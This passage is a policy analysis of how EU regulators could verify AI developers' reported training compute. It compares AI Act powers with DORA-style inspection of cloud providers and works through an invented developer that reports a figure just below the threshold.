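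A developer could also train at several sites at once. This requires more regular communication between the sites, so network records would be more informative. But methods that need less communication make such runs easier to spread out and harder to notice. Rahman and Tajdari pointed out that catching split runs depends on each cloud provider's ability to recognise training on its own machines. An inspector at one site could help establish what happened there, but would need records from the other sites to calculate the run's total compute.

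The saved copies of the model that Shavit proposes could help link the parts of the training run, because the last copy at Alder should closely match the first at the rival cloud. But both providers would need chips that make trustworthy copies.

### Accounting for all the chips' time

An inspector could ask the developer to account for what all its chips did, without trying to identify every operation. Alder's 50,000 chips provide 2.9 million chip-days over 58 days. The developer says training used half of these, or 1.45 million, and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

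The inspector could check the training by choosing parts of the run at random and having a trusted data centre repeat them from the developer's records. Matching results would support the claim that the declared training took place. The developer might then show that another 1.16 million chip-days went to serving customers on groups of chips with connections too slow for large-scale training. That would leave 290,000 chip-days unexplained, enough for another 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation. The inspector would need more evidence to rule out a second model at the AI Act's threshold.

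Keeping the necessary records is relatively easy, and Scher and Thiergart thought developers could start within a year. Repeating the work is more sensitive because the trusted data centre needs the developer's code, data and partly trained model, and a leak could be disastrous for the developer. The inspector might need to send out only a short answer, such as whether the results matched, but both sides would still have to trust the data centre's security.

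*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposed six layers of checks so that verification would not depend on a single method. These include monitoring on the chips, sensors and network taps outside them, and evidence from staff. Interviews and protected ways to report wrongdoing could help when the technical records are ambiguous. For instance, an engineer might know that the team used "customer service" as the name for a training job.

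### What developers report and what outsiders estimate

Outsiders often estimate a model's training compute from public information about the developer's chips and the length of the run. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations.

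An honest estimate could be wrong. For example, an analyst might know that a developer had 50,000 chips for 116 days and assume that it used them all at 40% utilisation, which gives 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer trained on only 20,000 of them, the true figure would be 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A large gap between the estimate and the developer's report would therefore be a reason to investigate, but would not show that the developer had lied.

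The company's statement does not settle the matter either. It covers "most" of the year's models, does not give an exact total for each one, and comes from the party whose figures an inspector would want to check. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the statement, noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26. According to the post, the company had clarified that its figure included reinforcement learning and other later training.

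There are some reasons to take Anthropic's statement about its training compute seriously. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons and that publishing them had a downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also supported lowering a proposed regulatory threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, which could bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. These reasons concern the company's motives, though, and an inspector would still need records to check the figures.

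In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to give independent evaluators about the same access to internal systems and data as its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as how the company allocates computing. With that access, they might be able to compare its job logs with bills from several cloud providers and find a training run that an inspector could not detect from any single data centre.

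## Applying the DORA model to clouds that host AI training

An inspector who wants a cloud provider's billing records or job logs needs a law that obliges the provider to hand them over. DORA creates that duty only for services to financial entities. The EU AI Act addresses training compute, but its powers over general-purpose models apply to the models' developers rather than to cloud providers.

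### What the AI Act already allows

The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about a model, test it and fine its developer.

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, gives the Commission the power to demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must state how much computing the training used and how long it took, even for a model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers that release a model below that threshold under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep this documentation, so the Commission would have to ask them for the figures separately.

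If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access the Commission can require, including access to the source code, the weights (the numbers that training produces) and the "infrastructure used for hosting" the model. The developer may have to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. These rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

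Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, refuse access or supply false information can be fined up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. He also gave a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information, but Article 101 does not include one.

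The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

None of these articles gives officials a right to enter a building or to question a cloud provider about its customer. The power to "inspect" described in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) covers tests of the model. The phrase about hosting infrastructure more naturally refers to a remote login, because the regulation only fills in the details of Article 92, which concerns access by technical means. The Commission might still argue that the phrase includes a visit to the machines. The machines that host a finished model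 may also be in a different data centre from those that trained it.

### The inspection power added in 2026

The EU added a power of entry to the AI Act in 2026, but for a different purpose. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July. The new enforcement powers applied from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

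The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, inserts an Article 75a that goes further than DORA in some respects. AI Office staff can enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy its data, question its employees and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if appropriate. The AI Office must seek court authorisation where national law requires it.

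This power covers AI systems, the products people use, such as chatbots. The general-purpose model is the trained component inside such a system. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and the model, with some exceptions, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The amendments did not change the main duties of model developers or the Commission's powers to enforce them.

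The AI Office could therefore enter a developer's Dublin office to check whether its chatbot marks generated images as the law requires, but not to check how much compute went into the underlying model. It is less clear whether the AI Office could use compute records that inspectors came across during such a visit. Article 75a lets it use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include the rules on models. In competition cases, however, the EU courts have held that officials may not use documents outside the stated purpose of an inspection, although they may open a new inquiry into what they happened to see. It would be safer to ask the developer for the records again under Article 91.

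Article 75a also does not apply to companies that only rent out servers, because it covers only "operators". The definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* includes providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Google and Microsoft are operators when they offer their own AI systems, but not when they only host someone else's training.

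A hall that a developer rents inside a cloud provider's data centre is a harder case. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a product safety law on which Article 75a relies, allows entry to any premises that a company "uses" for its business. But Article 75a refers to premises "of the operator", and the recitals forbid the AI Office from using the broader power to avoid the article's limits.

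### The template part by part

The comparison below considers which parts of DORA would work for AI training.

| Part | Under DORA | What could carry over | What would have to change, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Financial firms depend on the provider | Yearly designation, with a chance to reply | Measure AI computing capacity, because banks' dependence does not show where training takes place |
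| Scope | ICT services to financial entities | Access to shared equipment and software | Cover all large-scale training, including an owner's own |
| Inspectors | EU and national financial supervisors | Joint teams with one lead authority | Add specialists in AI training and chips, whom financial supervisors rarely employ |
| Information powers | Records from the critical provider | Binding demands and certified copies | Cover individual customers' computing, because the claim concerns one customer |
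| Entry | Business premises in the EU, without force | Entry and seals | Add police help and clear rules for rented halls, because a developer may have something to hide |
| Notice | Reasonable notice, with two exceptions | The same rule | Order the companies to keep their logs first, because logs are easy to delete |
| Reach abroad | Provider's consent and no official objection | An EU subsidiary and cooperation agreements | Tie evidence to sales in the EU, because much training happens elsewhere |
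| Sanctions | Daily payments for refusing to cooperate | Daily payments | Add fines for false statements, because accuracy is the point of the check |
| Funding | Fees based on revenue from financial customers | Full recovery of costs | Base fees on AI capacity, because an owner that trains its own models earns no rent |

The trigger for oversight would need a numerical threshold. A site with about 3,200 of the chips used in the earlier examples could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, but covering every site of that size would include many modest clouds. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP per second, or 100,000 of the same chips. A cluster just below that limit could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over a day at full speed. One compromise would be to routinely inspect sites with more than 10,000 chips and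 to inspect smaller ones only when there was reason for suspicion.

DORA's registers would be useful here too. If developers had to list every cloud they rented for training, the inspectorate could compare their lists with the cloud providers' lists of large customers. It would easily notice an omission unless both companies made it.

Staffing might be harder to copy. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cited a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain to increase the staff who supervise general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. Neither figure allows for teams that visit data centres. Outside experts could help, but the European Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and people who have recently run large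 training clusters are likely to have worked for one of those developers.

Unannounced visits matter more for checking records than for checking chips, because a developer could not easily remove 10,000 chips from a hall in the week before a visit but could relabel a training job in minutes. Article 75a already lets the AI Office order companies to keep data about AI systems, and a compute inspectorate would need a similar power over both the developer and the cloud provider.

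The 2026 amendments also offer a better model for sanctions than DORA. Periodic penalty payments for AI systems can reach 5% of average daily turnover, compared with 1% under DORA. For the invented Alder Cloud, this would raise the maximum from about €2.7 million to €14 million a day. The AI Office can use these payments to obtain correct and complete answers during an inspection, and it can fine a company for giving false answers. Article 101 mentions periodic payments for model developers in passing but provides only for fines.

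### DORA stops at financial services

A Lead Overseer has little reason to ask what a developer does with Alder's AI chips, even where the chips share equipment with banks' servers. Officials expect AI developers themselves to be designated as critical providers, but this would make little difference. The overseers could then ask whether a model that banks use for fraud checks stays available and how the developer tests new versions, but the total number of operations used in training has almost no bearing on either question.

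Compute inspections therefore need a new legal mandate, which the EU can create. It adopted both DORA and the AI Act mainly under its power to harmonise rules for the internal market, and that power is not limited to finance. It can also act fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the latest changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the new inspection powers applied less than nine months later. That step was easier, though, because national authorities already had similar powers over products, whereas a duty on cloud providers to reveal what their customers do would be new.

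Legislators might achieve much of the same result with a smaller change, by extending Article 91 so that the Commission could ask a cloud provider how many chips a named developer rented and when. This would not require an inspectorate, and the Commission could decide later whether it also needed to visit the site.

### Checking resilience and checking a claim

A Lead Overseer assesses whether Alder manages its risks well enough to keep banks' services running, while a compute inspector would check whether Alder's customer told the truth about something that has already happened.

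Inspectors checking AI training would need stronger proof than DORA's inspectors do. If DORA's inspectors are unsure whether a backup would work, they can still recommend a better one, and banks will be safer even if the old one was adequate. But if a developer reported using 8 × 10^24 FLOP and inspectors concluded that it used 1.2 × 10^25, the developer could face a fine and would probably challenge the evidence in court.

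A compute inspector would use many of the same logs, copies and interviews that DORA's inspectors used to disprove Alder's claim about moving services to Dublin. Alder may be a more reliable source about its customers than about itself, because it has a reason to hide its own weaknesses but needs accurate rental records to get paid.

That advantage is weaker when the cloud provider has a financial interest in the developer. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. An inspectorate would want some evidence that neither the provider nor the developer controlled, such as the chip maker's sales records.

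DORA also has no rule for deciding an uncertain case. Suppose the evidence shows that a developer used between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, a range that includes the threshold. Legislators could require developers to keep records that would settle the question, and treat the model as above the threshold if the records were missing. Tax authorities do something similar when they estimate what a business owes because it cannot produce its accounts. The rule would be harsh on a small developer that lost its logs by accident, so it would need an exception for honest mistakes.

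### Developers that own their data centres

Google trains its models largely in its own data centres. Meta and xAI have also built large sites for themselves, including xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. In these cases there is no independent cloud provider whose bills an inspector could compare with the developer's report.

DORA exempts suppliers within a financial group from its oversight. An AI law that copied this exemption too closely could leave out the part of Google that provides computing to its own researchers.

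The law could instead apply to any site above a certain capacity, whoever owned it. Inspectors would have the same right to enter Google's data centre as Alder's, but at Google's they would rely more on records from chip makers and electricity companies, and on their own meters. Because this evidence mainly gives an upper limit on how much computing a site has done, the inspectorate would probably need to visit sites like Google's more often, or have the developer repeat randomly chosen parts of its training under supervision.

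Ownership and operation of a data centre are sometimes split between companies. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle runs the servers and OpenAI uses them. An inspector there would have three sets of records to compare, but a law must specify which company has to give inspectors access.

### Training sites in the United States

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for the EU and all other countries combined. The exact shares are uncertain because the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity and companies have built much larger clusters since. Even so, an inspectorate that could visit only EU sites would miss most of the large training runs it was meant to check.

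Article 36 of DORA would not solve this problem, because it requires the site owner's consent and lets the foreign authority object. A developer that had reported a false figure would have a strong reason to refuse.

The EU has more influence over the sale of the finished model. The AI Act applies to developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the European Commission explains. Legislators could require those developers to support their compute figures with a report by an approved auditor. DORA's rules on contracts are a useful precedent because they give banks and their supervisors audit rights that extend outside the EU. Under a similar rule, a developer could train in Texas only if its contract with the cloud provider let the auditor count the chips and read the job logs there.

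This would work best for developers with many European customers. A developer could still withhold a model from the EU, and the rule would not cover a model that a company used only inside its American offices. The US government could also forbid the auditor to take records out of the country.

Cooperation with American authorities would reduce these problems, but there is little existing cooperation to build on. The EU and the United States both belong to an international network that, according to Christoph, is developing shared approaches to evaluating and documenting AI models. Its members could agree on how to count training compute, but this would not give either side a right to inspect the other's data centres.

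### A report just below the threshold

Suppose Birch, an invented AI developer, rents 10,000 chips in Alder's Frankfurt data centre. It tells the AI Office that training its new model took 23 days at 40% utilisation and used 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 20% below the threshold, so Birch does not notify the Commission that the model poses systemic risk. Alder's records show that Birch rented the chips for 46 days. If Birch trained the model throughout, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Birch says it used the chips to serve customers for the second half of that period.

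| Action | Financial overseers | AI Office | Purpose-built inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Birch's compute records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Demand Birch's rental records from Alder | Only if they bear on services to banks | No | Yes |
| Enter the Frankfurt data centre | Yes, to examine services to banks | Not to check the model | Yes |
| Test the model | No | Yes, if the conditions for an evaluation are met | Possibly, with the AI Office |
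| Fine Birch for a false answer | No | Yes | Yes, if the law provides for it |

The EBA, as Alder's Lead Overseer, might notice Birch's activity by chance while checking whether Frankfurt had enough power for the banks. It could not investigate the discrepancy, because the European Supervisory Authorities place services to non-financial customers outside their oversight. DORA's secrecy rules would also prevent it from passing the records to the AI Office unless another law allowed this.

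The AI Office could get further by asking Birch for its training logs and its invoices from Alder, which would reveal the 46 days. If it suspected that Birch had altered the invoices, it could ask Alder for the originals, but Alder would have no duty to answer and might owe Birch confidentiality. Birch could permit Alder to reply, and a refusal would look suspicious but would not prove anything.

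An evaluation would provide only part of the answer. Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token (a short piece of text) in the training data. The weights might show that Birch's model has 100 billion parameters. The model would then have processed about 13 trillion tokens if training used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 27 trillion if it used 1.6 × 10^25. The weights do not record the number of tokens processed, so the evaluators would need the training records again.

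Birch's report might also be honest but wrong. The Commission's 2025 guidelines allow a 30% error margin in compute estimates, so an estimate of 8 × 10^24 could mean actual compute of up to 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

The AI Office might not need to settle the number. The European Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk because of their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. If Birch's model were as capable as the most advanced ones, designating it could be quicker than proving how long the training lasted, but would not establish whether Birch had lied. If Birch had lied and its annual turnover was €200 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million, because the limit is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which would be €6 million.

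A purpose-built inspectorate would start by ordering both companies to preserve their records. It could then take the rental data directly from Alder, check how the chips were connected and ask engineers what ran during the last 23 days. Birch's explanation would be convincing if the logs showed thousands of short requests from users, but if they showed one job running on all 10,000 chips for 46 days, Birch would have to explain why its report covered only half of the job.

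The inspectorate could still reach the wrong conclusion. Birch might have served customers in Frankfurt for those 23 days, as it said, while it continued training the model on another cloud outside the EU. The Frankfurt records would then support its account of what happened there, even though the model's total was too low.

### Proposals and objections

The proposals closest to financial-style oversight, such as the one by Heim and colleagues, ask cloud providers to check and report on their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

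These proposals make the cloud provider responsible for reporting, whereas DORA lets a public authority examine the provider. The two approaches would complement each other, because an authority that received such reports would need a way to check them.

Commentators on the AI Act have mostly compared it with other EU laws. Christoph considered the closest precedent for the AI Office to be the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. National Law Review likened the office's new powers over AI systems to those of competition regulators. In both cases, an authority investigates a company's own conduct, so the comparisons offer less guidance on how to obtain evidence from a company that only supplied the machines.

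Developers have reason to worry about trade secrets, because competitors can learn what a company is planning from the size and timing of a training run, even without seeing its code. DIGITALEUROPE raised similar concerns when it asked for the right to redact documents under DORA. The European Commission has some protections for trade secrets in cases against model developers. If Birch contested a fine, named outside lawyers and experts could normally see the full file, including anything Alder had supplied, while Birch's employees would see a version without other companies' secrets. In exceptional cases, the Commission could withhold a document even from the outside experts.

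Security is harder to reconcile with good evidence. AWS's concern about how authorities store sensitive information would also apply to a file on the EU's largest AI clusters. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading records on site and taking nothing away, but, as with the Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon, this would weaken their evidence. They could instead leave a log with Alder and take its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the log. If anyone changed the log, the code would no longer match. Alder would still have to keep the log, so the law would need a penalty for losing it.

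The cost to companies should be manageable if the inspectorate covers only large sites. Suppose the inspectorate costs €20 million a year and covers sites with one million AI chips. The fee would be €20 per chip a year, while a chip costs tens of thousands of euros to buy. Birch's 10,000 chips would add €200,000 a year to Alder's bill. Engineers' time with inspectors could cost more, particularly if a visit interrupts a training run.

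Another objection is that the threshold may not be worth enforcing. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the EU might be relying on an outdated compute limit, and that dozens of models could soon exceed it. Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the limit, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising the limit to 10^26 FLOP would leave inspectors with fewer cases to check. But according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If so, the higher limit would exclude some highly capable models.
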